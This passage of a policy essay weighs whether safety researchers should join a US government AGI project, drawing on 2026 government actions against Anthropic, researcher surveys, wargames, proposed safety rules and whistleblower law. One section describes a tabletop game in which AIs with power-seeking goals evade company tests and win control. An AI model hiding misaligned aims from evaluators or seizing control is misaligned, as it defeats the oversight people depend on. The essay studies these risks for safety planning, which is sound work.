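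Late in June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls completely. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risks of them reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. An outsider can't tell from that phrase whether the safeguards had improved, the first assessment had been wrong or the politics had changed.

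This was a push for more caution as well as more control. Other governments shared the fear of cyberattacks, so it wasn't just a pretext for controlling Anthropic. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports a joint warning from allied intelligence agencies that month. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

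The order is relevant to Aschenbrenner's argument that regulation would be too slow during an intelligence explosion. The government took two of the world's most capable models off the market within about a day, without owning the company or merging it with others. But the order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from building the next models. If the greatest danger comes from AI systems that a developer uses internally to speed up its research, an order like this would leave most of that danger in place.

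### Proposals for government shareholdings

A few days before the export order, the government was discussing whether to become a part-owner of the same companies. Trump said on 5 June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the companies. The details were unsettled, but *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) describes several ideas: OpenAI would donate shares to the government, an investment fund would hold them, and households might receive a dividend. White House officials had reportedly discussed this with Sam Altman for over a year.

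The government was already taking shares in other technology companies. In May the Commerce Department agreed to give nine companies about $2 billion for quantum computing in exchange for equity, including a stake of about 1% in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. A 1% stake gives the government very little say in what a company builds, but the 50% stake Senator Sanders proposed could give it a great deal, depending on the shares' voting rights.

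Lichtenberg links Trump's version to growing anger about AI among the president's own supporters. It had little to do with caution. Lichtenberg reports that the White House had repeatedly blocked Republican attempts to restrict the industry over job losses and child safety. Sharing the profits might calm the supporters' anger without slowing the companies down.

Owning a stake in AI companies could even make the government less willing to slow them down. Suppose it owned 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a safety delay would reduce the company's value by 5%. Ordering the delay would cost the government $5 billion, and voters who expected a dividend might notice the loss. But a large enough stake could also let a cautious government insist on a delay as a shareholder, so the effect would depend on who held the shareholder votes and what they wanted.

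### The arguments over state control

Thierer argues against state ownership in an article for the R Street Institute. He Thinks markets show which ideas work because companies can try different ones. He says that if the state were a co-owner, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical solutions to develop. He prefers broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

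Thierer's argument that state ownership reduces innovation applies to safety research too. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, and a single owner could abandon a promising one because an official preferred another. That could matter even to a safety-minded researcher who wants AI to develop more slowly. The general rules Thierer prefers would take time to write and might not stop a particular dangerous model.

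The case for state control is mostly about accountability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute's senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But he argues that a company that becomes part of military systems shouldn't keep a private veto over lawful operations, because voters can't remove its executives.

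This is a good argument about who should make military decisions, and Amodei agreed that the department makes them, not private companies. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. The government could have accepted and kept full control of its operations, but it also tried to cut Anthropic off from its other customers. The argument also doesn't help if the law is out of date, which was Amodei's worry about surveillance. "All lawful uses" allows anything the law doesn't prohibit, and no American law yet defines when a superintelligence is safe enough to use.

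### A secret with a safety reason

Sometimes the government and the companies have wanted the same kind of caution. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They didn't name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

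The secrecy is understandable because a published method would help attackers until everyone had replaced the weak algorithms. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses don't affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both plan to finish switching to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change.

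Anthropic had treated a less dangerous discovery differently. In July its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. The company explained both attacks publicly because neither affected any system in use.

The December secrecy was also narrower than the White House's order that the testing centre stop publishing reports on models. The public learned that the weaknesses existed and what to do about them, and only the details stayed secret. The American government also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. A state project could handle a dangerous finding about its own AI similarly, by announcing the problem and letting another government check it.

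But the companies made the announcement, not the government. A government that learns of such a weakness first may also be tempted to use it to read other countries' messages. There is no public evidence that American officials have done so, and it is far too early to judge how well they have handled the discovery.

### How well this predicts a state project

All these events took place within a year, under one president. A project that started in 2028 would come under a new president in January 2029, around the time Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion. That president might be more or less cautious than the current one, and might also inherit powers that this administration was the first to use on an AI company.

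The government was also acting as a customer, a regulator or a possible investor, not running a laboratory. If a model the Pentagon has bought fails, the Pentagon can blame the supplier. If the government had built the model itself, officials would be responsible for any failure, which might make them more careful or more eager to hide it. They would also know more about the model than Lutnick probably did when he wrote to Anthropic.

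Different parts of the government also treated Anthropic differently. By April, while the Pentagon was defending its claim that Anthropic was a threat, the NSA had reportedly begun using Mythos, and the White House was holding talks with Amodei that the company called productive. Much of a researcher's experience in a state project could depend on which department ran it. Friendly contacts also attract less attention than lawsuits, so the public record may make relations look worse than they usually are.

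The officials' motives are the hardest part to judge. Lin concluded from a few weeks of meetings, emails and social media posts that the government wanted to make an example of a critic, while Katsas concluded from the same evidence that it wanted a reliable supplier. Officials may well have wanted both. A researcher deciding whether to join can be more confident about what happened. Anthropic said its model wasn't ready for a particular use, and within three days of the meeting with Hegseth, the president had ordered the whole government to stop using it.

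## What surveys and simulation games show

We know from the disputes of 2026 what officials did to AI companies, but not how many researchers would still agree to work for the government. Two surveys from 2019 and 2020 provide some evidence, although neither mentions an AGI project. Simulation games, in which people play governments and companies, give a rough idea of what might happen in a race between them.

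### Willingness to work for the Pentagon

In *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked whether the American technology industry really refused to work with the Defense Department. All three worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020, they emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American cities, and 160 (4%) replied.

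In a CSET survey, 140 people said how they felt about working on an AI project funded by the defence department. Of these, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. The low response rate is a serious problem because people with particular views about the military may have been more likely to reply. CSET tried not mentioning defence in the invitation and found no clear difference in the response rate, which is mildly reassuring.

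The survey also included an experiment in which each person read about one of five contracts that their employer might bid for and said whether they would work on it. Among those who read about a project to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing, compared with 42% for augmented reality headsets to help American soldiers fight. Only 19 people read about the headsets, so sampling error alone gives the 42% figure a range of roughly 23% to 64%. Still, average willingness was significantly higher for the humanitarian contracts than for the battlefield ones.

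Officials could describe an AGI project as a programme to cure diseases or as a way to beat China, and their choice might affect who applied. Among people who already felt positive about the department's projects, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to work on one, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. Warnings about China may therefore mostly attract people who already view such projects favourably.

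The opponents mainly objected to how the department might use their work. Security clearances put off more of the people who felt positive than of the opponents, so secrecy could drive away some of a project's natural supporters, while relaxing it might win over few critics. Just over 40% of respondents said a stronger commitment to managing safety and security risks would make them more willing. But when Aiken and colleagues asked about the AI ethics principles the department had adopted that February, over half said these made no difference, and two-thirds hadn't heard of them.

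CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* later compared these results with those of another survey. In both, most technology professionals were willing to work on Defense Department projects, although their answers varied with the intended use.

These results give little support to the idea that refusals would stop a project. If the respondents were typical, the 38% would amount to about 1,500 of the 4,000 people CSET emailed, five times the size of a core team of 300. Willing safety specialists could be much harder to find because there are far fewer of them, and nobody has measured their willingness in the same way.

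### Whom researchers trust with advanced AI

A slightly earlier survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), came closer to the question of who should build AGI. It went to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of it in September and October 2019. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had fewer citations.

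Survey respondents rated how much they trusted various organisations to act in the public's best interests, supposing that each could strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal of trust), and each person rated five organisations chosen at random. The table compares some of the averages with those from a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which used slightly different questions.

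| Organisation | AI researchers | American public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intergovernmental research body like CERN | 2.08 | 1.30 |
| United Nations | 1.74 | 1.06 |
| Microsoft | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| Google | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| US government | 0.94 | 1.05 |
| US military (researchers working in the US only) | 0.73 | 1.56 |
| Facebook | 0.58 | 0.78 |

OpenAI scored 1.50 among the researchers. Merging OpenAI, Microsoft and Google into an American state project in 2019 would therefore have moved their work from organisations that researchers trusted moderately to one they trusted less. A military project would have had a larger problem, because researchers trusted the armed forces about half as much as the public did.

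The researchers rated scientific associations and a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries fund, highest. An international AGI project might therefore find recruits more easily than a national one. But only 54% of respondents worked in North America, and the others had less reason to trust the US government. Researchers outside the United States gave their own governments an average of 1.33, about the same as Google's score, so the US government's low score may partly reflect a dislike of foreign governments.

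The researchers also cared much less about China than most advocates of a state project do. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for technology companies and governments to manage 13 problems over the next ten years. The researchers gave their lowest average rating, 1.77 out of 3, to reducing the risks of US-China competition, which the public rated 2.52. The wording could explain some of this, because a researcher might fear the competition but doubt that governments and companies could reduce it.

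These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic didn't exist in 2019, and OpenAI had only recently stopped being a pure non-profit. Researchers have since seen how OpenAI treated its Superalignment team and how the government treated Anthropic, and either could have changed their minds.

### Threats to resign

In the same 2019 survey, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons for their country's military, compared with 6% for military logistics. If their own employer decided to develop such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, though people find it easier to say they would resign than to do it.

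In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in images, and several people resigned. The gap between thousands of signatures and several resignations is a reason to discount the 31%, though the comparison isn't exact because autonomous weapons are a more extreme case than Maven.

The protest worked anyway, because Google decided not to renew the contract. Google could drop that work and continue its main business, but a state AGI project could hardly stop working for the state.

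The surveys may also measure the wrong decision for employees whose companies merged into a project, since they would be choosing whether to leave rather than whether to apply. Someone who would never apply to the Pentagon might stay, at least for a while, if it took over their company and they kept the same colleagues and research.

### What the newer surveys leave out

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have covered whether AI researchers, company staff or safety specialists would join a state AGI project, or whether they favour nationalisation. The newer surveys cover related questions or other groups of people.

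*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, reports the views of 59 people connected with the Summit on Existential Security on the danger from AI and how soon AGI will arrive. They include some of the people whose decisions about joining a government-run project would matter most. One reader pointed out that people who think AGI is far away, or not very dangerous, are less likely to become safety leaders. That makes the survey a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general, but it is less of a problem for predicting whom a project's safety team might attract. A similar survey on willingness to join such a project would be cheap to run.

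A better survey could copy CSET's experiment. It could describe the same AGI project to everyone but vary who ran it, how secret it was and whether its safety staff could stop a deployment, then compare how many people said they would accept a job. People might not act on their answers, but the survey would show which of these features affected what they said.

A newer survey covers the kind of people who might supervise a project. The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit think tank, launched it on 30 April 2026, soon after news of Anthropic's Mythos, and it is the basis for the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority put the risk of an AI-caused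 catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership.

The survey suggests that security officials might be more sympathetic to a safety researcher's warnings than the US-China commission's call for a race implies. But a respondent who puts the risk exactly at their limit would still accept it, and many respondents no longer hold office. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which opposes an AGI race, supported the survey, though that alone doesn't make the answers wrong.

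The American public seems to prefer shared control. In a nationally representative survey, 2,000 adults chose among six options for managing the most powerful AI systems, including the US government, a private company and no oversight. They preferred multinational and public-private partnerships, even though they had earlier rated American dominance in AI as very important. Aschenbrenner's joint venture is a kind of public-private partnership, so its supporters could claim some public backing, but the survey results don't show how much power the public partner should have.

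### Four teams in an AI race

Simulation games can at least make players work through what happens when one government's decision forces another to respond, which surveys can't show. The longest-running published example is Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes it after 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

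In the 2019 design, two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. The teams might be the United States, China, Google and Baidu, for example. In each turn:

1. Every team secretly chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of.
2. It also divides its research effort among technologies on a chart that shows which discoveries depend on which others.
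3. The facilitator reveals and resolves all the choices together, taking account of each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength.

A state team can try to take over a company if its players think of it. But the team has only two policy actions, so a takeover would leave it less able to negotiate with the other state or respond to a crisis. Real governments have more staff than a team in the game, but a president's attention is similarly limited.

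The facilitators found that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing the risk of catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements, but these weren't always robust. Corporate and national interests were hard to reconcile. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could completely change the direction of AI development.

These lessons fit the case for a state project in one respect, because a merger would remove some conflicts between companies and their government. They don't suggest that a merger would be enough, since the other state would remain a rival, and the facilitators put more weight on cooperation between rivals than on who owned the laboratories.

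The study is a weak basis for estimating how often a state would take over AI development. It draws on structured interviews with three senior facilitators about patterns they had noticed, and people remember dramatic games better than dull ones. Even an exact count would mostly describe what players chose to do under the game's rules. The 43 games also aren't independent tests if the same facilitators decide what works in each.

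Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and it puts players in something like a race from the start, so it would be surprising if it made racing look safe. Three of the paper's four authors also helped to develop the game, so they may have seen in the results the lessons they had built into it. The more useful results are the ones that no rule required, such as players repeatedly negotiating agreements and then struggling to keep them.

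### When the government is cautious

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, has a tabletop exercise in which one player acts as the AI. That player draws the AI's goals at random from a set that includes aligned, misaligned and mixed goals. Two runs of the game had almost opposite results.

In the first game, the American executive branch was far more competent and worried about AI than the participants expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second game, China was the competent and worried country, the other human players behaved roughly as people expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily. China had less computing power and influence to bargain with, and couldn't even persuade Brazil to support its proposal.

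The comparison suggests that caution is more effective in the country that is ahead, and supporters of an American project hope to use that advantage. But the organisers decided in advance that the American government would be cautious, so the game isn't evidence of how likely a real administration is to behave that way. The winning government also led an agreement between countries, which it could do without owning an AI company. In addition, the second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Kokotajlo thought China could have bargained more aggressively.

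In the second game, the American companies' tests missed the AI's desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which that AI would have avoided anyway. A state project's safety team could make the same mistake. When people fought over control of an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions, so an official title might count for less in such a fight than access to the machines.

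Non-nuclear missiles also destroyed data centres during the game. Rendall and his co-authors find such an attack hard to imagine before an intelligence explosion is clearly under way. Some players considered the attack worth the risk, but one game isn't evidence that Rendall and his co-authors are wrong, particularly since this one started so late.

### When the state has backed the developer

A different set of exercises more closely resembles the conflict of interest inside a state project. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants in three sessions faced a crisis over FlowGPT, a fictional model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Because the state had publicly supported and funded the model's developer, acting against the company meant admitting that the government had made a mistake.

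This problem was among the six issues that dominated discussion in all three sessions. The scenario's designers wrote the government's support into the story, so the exercise doesn't show how often such conflicts occur. It does suggest that people playing officials found the embarrassment a real obstacle, even though their own careers weren't at stake. Officials who had built the model themselves would probably find the admission even harder.

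In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over the attacks. Even if a safety researcher had won the argument about FlowGPT by then, that would not necessarily have stopped the attacks.

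## Conditions proposed for joining and whether they would hold

Many people think that whether a safety researcher should join depends on the project's rules, because officials embarrassed by its failings would find it harder to ignore those failings if they had accepted binding rules beforehand. Several writers have proposed specific rules. But the government would have to enforce most of them against itself, and could change them once the researchers had joined.

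### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse assumes that the US government has already merged AGI development into one project, and considers how to make it less dangerous. The paper announces four priorities but sets out only three:

- The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, and whether it is on course to solve the problem in time.
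- It should keep the option of giving up the rush to AGI if the evidence suggests that nobody can build it safely.
- It should plan from the start for what happens after AGI, including how to use an advantage without violence.

Seven safety features would put these priorities into practice.

| Feature | How it would work | What safety staff would gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information escalation | Teams report at set intervals, whenever computing power grows by a set factor, and whenever a model shows a listed ability | A fast route to the leaders, and a panel to settle technical disputes |
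| Pause protocols | Any technical worker can halt a training run, but a longer pause needs senior approval | A short halt without permission |
| Board oversight | Experts with legal powers from Congress approve large training runs and new uses of a model | A binding decision, if they convince the board |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the precautions, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage | Evidence from colleagues who don't manage the project |
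| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals and plan for crises such as stolen weights or an internal coup | A check on claims that a rival is close |
| Verification project | A separate laboratory develops ways to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI | Jobs with fewer secrecy rules |
| Automated research plan | The board limits how much AI systems can speed up research and how much authority they have | Time to review the AI's work |

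Even junior staff would have the power to halt a training run. They would contact a senior colleague on duty, who would stay away from the model to avoid being manipulated by it. Within about an hour, the person who called the halt would have to justify it to the audit and risk teams. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board within several more hours. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line stop it.

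A spy or an opponent of AGI could abuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. But mistaken halts under the stronger version seem unlikely to waste much training time. If each of 300 staff mistakenly halted training for one hour a year, the project would lose 300 of 8,760 hours, or about 3.4%, plus the time it took to restart.

Only the board could order a lasting stop. Technical teams would have to give the board a safety case before training a model, after the main stage of training, before using the model internally and before giving it new permissions. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority agreed. On a board of five that needed four votes, two members with doubts could block a model. That would put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, as NASA's investigators wanted for the shuttle.

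Hastings-Woodhouse proposes choosing the board's members in much the same way as those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, whereas the AGI board's decisions on technical safety would be binding. But a president who wanted to race to build AGI could nominate people who thought the danger was small. It would be hard to call them unqualified, because experts disagree so much about AI risk.

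The dissent channel would give staff less power than the board, but it would ensure that their objections were formally considered. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, considers a technical objection. An AGI project could add a representative to speak for an employee who wanted to stay anonymous, and the employee could appeal.

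Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, so obeying these rules would delay AGI. A government that started the project to win a race would therefore have the most reason to reject the rules that give safety staff real authority. The verification project may be the easiest part to join with a clear conscience. It could work outside the most secret areas and with other countries, and its results would help governments agree on a halt.

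### Rules for stopping a race

*Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), by William Saunders, offers eight principles for people involved in that race. Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, partly on the Superalignment team. He wanted rules that would still guide him if he became biased, misinformed or manipulated, because each step towards a disaster can seem reasonable to the person taking it.

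Two of the principles concern decisions that could cause a disaster:

- Leaders should seek authority from as broad and legitimate a group as they can. Keeping Congress uninformed would need an extremely good reason, and ideally the public and other countries would have a say too. A vague fear of leaks isn't enough.
- Nobody should impose a serious risk on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are much larger, perhaps ten times the costs, and independent people should review that evidence.

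Four more principles concern races. A project should write down when it would stop, keep checking how close its rivals are, compare the harm of losing with the risks of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as diplomacy. Under the last two principles, people should not give power to anyone they can't hold to account, and should notice when they can no longer follow their own principles. Saunders's warning signs include bad decisions that nobody corrects and leaders who withhold important information. He thinks leaving is then the safest default.

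The rule about stopping comes from the Manhattan Project, which continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed. A reader of Saunders's post suggested holding a special meeting whenever a reason for racing disappears. In an AGI project, the trigger might be intelligence that China isn't close to building superintelligence. Few safety researchers would see that intelligence, so most would depend on others to report it honestly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests keeping the geopolitics division separate from the teams building AGI so that the division has no reason to exaggerate a rival's progress.

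Saunders suggests that a company could stop making its models more capable and keep its staff working on making them reliable, and a state project could do the same. But he also thinks a 1-in-1,000 chance of doom was probably too high for the first atomic test. Nobody today could show that a superintelligence project was safer than that, so anyone who applied the same limit would probably have to refuse to join.

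### A project with several governments

Some researchers who would refuse to join an American project might join an international one. The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a detailed design for such a project in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He bases it on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together.

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block a major decision.

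Continuing a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently insist on it. But half of the computing power would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. MacAskill admits the United States might not accept those switches. Alternatively, each country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

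The main reason to involve several governments is the risk of dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it might become a de facto world government. Forethought argues only that this danger makes a multilateral project more attractive. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. The agreement would also be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

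MacAskill expects the design to attract talented Americans who are reluctant to work for their own government, particularly under a president AI researchers dislike. The trust ratings in the 2019 survey of AI researchers give this some support. A safety researcher could also warn British or Japanese officials with access to the project, who might act on an alarming result that American officials ignored.

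The design wouldn't satisfy people who think nobody should build superintelligence soon. China could join only as a later member, so it might still see the project as a rival bloc. MacAskill also worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and has become more hesitant about the proposal since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

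### What the law protects

A recruit who wanted to warn Congress would depend partly on whistleblower law, which varies by employer. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. A 2013 law gave contractors similar protection, which Congress made permanent in 2016. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that such a danger could be hard to prove when experts disagree about whether and when AI will cause harm. No one has tested whether these laws protect people who use an internal dissent channel.

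Whistleblower protection is narrower for classified information. Staff can take classified evidence to an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, but the law doesn't protect them if they give it to the press. The contractor law also largely excludes work for intelligence agencies, which have a separate procedure for sending complaints through an inspector general to the congressional intelligence committees. A researcher would therefore probably have fewer options in a project run by the NSA than in one run by the Energy Department.

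Private AI staff have less protection if they warn about something dangerous but legal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change that by protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which listed it as still in committee in June 2026.

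That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended them to contractors. The House passed its version of the bill in July, but the Senate's 50–46 vote to bring its own version to the floor fell short. In September POGO (2026), a group that monitors the government, thought the final negotiations might use only the Senate committee's text, which would make it harder to add the amendment. There is no sign that either proposal has become law.

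Another bill would protect contractors' staff from retaliation even if a federal official ordered it. That could matter in a merged consortium, where an angry official might pressure a researcher's employer. The House debated the bill on 30 November 2026 but postponed the vote because too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

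On 20 November President Trump ordered government contractors to tell the White House about any congressional request and to follow its instructions on what to withhold. Contractors that disobey could lose their contracts, as Will (2026) reported in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government contracts, calls the order clearly unconstitutional. She notes that whistleblower law protects people who report misconduct to Congress, but not a contractor that loses its contract for answering a congressional request. A researcher could therefore lawfully warn Congress, but the White House could tell their employer not to confirm the warning.

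### Five terms and their weaknesses

A recruit could ask for five terms based on these proposals before joining. The table covers who could withdraw each one and whether the recruit would notice.

| Term | Who could take it away | Would the recruit notice? | A stronger version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power to delay a training run | The project's leaders, unless Congress protects it | Yes for a run they know about, but the project could start another in secret | A law that requires the board's approval for every large run |
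| Reserved computing power | Whoever controls the budget | They would see their own share, but perhaps not the total | A percentage of current capacity, with figures every quarter |
| A route to Congress | Only Congress could repeal its legal protection, but the White House could obstruct it | They might never learn whether a warning arrived | Named members with clearance, who must confirm that they received it |
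| The right to publish what isn't sensitive | Officials with the power to classify | Yes, when reviewers refuse or don't answer | A deadline for reviewers, and an appeal outside the project |
| Freedom to resign and speak | Officials could restrict speech more easily than resignation | Yes, but secrecy rules might stop them from proving it | A public statement that both sides approve in advance |

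Reserved computing power is probably the easiest of these conditions to check, unless it is promised as a share of a fixed total, as it was to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

With an agreed statement, a recruit could leave without hiding the reason, as Joseph Rotblat had to. The statement might be as simple as "I resigned over safety and have given Congress my reasons", which reveals no technical secret but would let Congress know to ask questions. The project might still refuse to approve such a statement, and the administration has been moving towards more secrecy. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that in September the administration was considering a large expansion of federal agencies' nondisclosure agreements.

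A promise in a contract would be fairly weak. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's bans on two uses of Claude, then demanded that the company remove them. A law would be stronger because officials couldn't cancel it alone, but they could interpret it narrowly or appoint people who didn't want to enforce it. The best terms would stop the project automatically unless somebody outside its management agreed to let it continue. Researchers then wouldn't have to discover a breach, prove it and find someone willing to act.

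### Bargaining before joining

One recruit has little chance of getting terms like these, but a group might. Suppose the project needs 20 experienced alignment researchers and only 30 people could do the work. If five of them insist on a board whose decisions are binding, the project can hire from the other 25. If 15 insist, the project is five researchers short and has to accept the condition, lower its standards or do less safety work.

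Researchers would have less bargaining power after they joined. The project's managers would know more about how to replace them, and the researchers would already have accepted its secrecy rules. If the state employed them directly, they might not have a union to negotiate for them. In August 2025 President Trump excluded several agencies from the federal collective bargaining law on the grounds that their main work concerned national security, according to the Center for Government Contracting's *DOGE Executive Orders*. An AGI project could easily be excluded on the same grounds.

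Protests from inside can still work. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sam Altman returned as chief executive within days. But the threat was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and staff would have no such alternative if all the leading developers merged.

If researchers bargained as a group before joining, the project could still break their agreement by offering some of them better pay or more senior posts. As with a refusal to join, the group would have more power if it included some of the engineers who train the models.

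### A resignation threshold set in advance

Recruits could also decide beforehand what would make them leave. This example uses the same risk points as the earlier one about an evaluator, and the numbers are again invented.

Suppose a recruit would lower the risk by 10 points if the leaders act on warnings. If the leaders ignore warnings, the recruit would raise it by 2 by speeding up the project and making it look safer. Working elsewhere would lower it by 1. If *p* is the probability that the leaders act on warnings, staying is better when:

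10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 1

The recruit should stay only while *p*, the probability that the leaders act on safety warnings, is above 25%. Suppose the recruit starts with *p* at 50% and decides that overriding a written safety objection without giving a reason will count as a breach. The recruit judges a breach to be twice as likely if the leaders ignore warnings as if they act on them. One breach would then lower *p* to 33%, and a second would lower it to 20%, which is below the threshold, so the recruit should plan to resign after the second.

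A recruit who could speak publicly after leaving would have reason to leave sooner. If a public warning raised the value of leaving from 1 point to 3, the threshold for leaving would rise to about 42%, and one breach would be enough to justify it. The leaders could also persuade the recruit to stay longer. Suppose they agreed to a delay they would rather avoid after the first breach, and leaders who act on warnings were three times as likely to do this as leaders who don't. The recruit's estimate that the leaders act on warnings would rise from 33% to 60%, and it would take three more breaches to bring it below 25%.

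These calculations are useful more for making the recruit choose specific events in advance than for their exact answers. Before starting, the recruit could give an unclassified list of those events to a trusted friend outside the project. The friend couldn't check whether the events had happened, but could ask whether the recruit still stood by the list. That might help if the job had gradually changed what the recruit considered normal.

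The result depends most on what the recruit would do in a careless project. Saunders would leave by default, whereas Buck Shlegeris would want a few worried people to stay. If staying when the leaders ignored warnings lowered the risk by 2 points, instead of raising it by 2, staying would be better than outside work that lowered it by 1 point, however many breaches there were. A recruit who agreed with Shlegeris would need a different reason to resign, such as an order to do something wrong.
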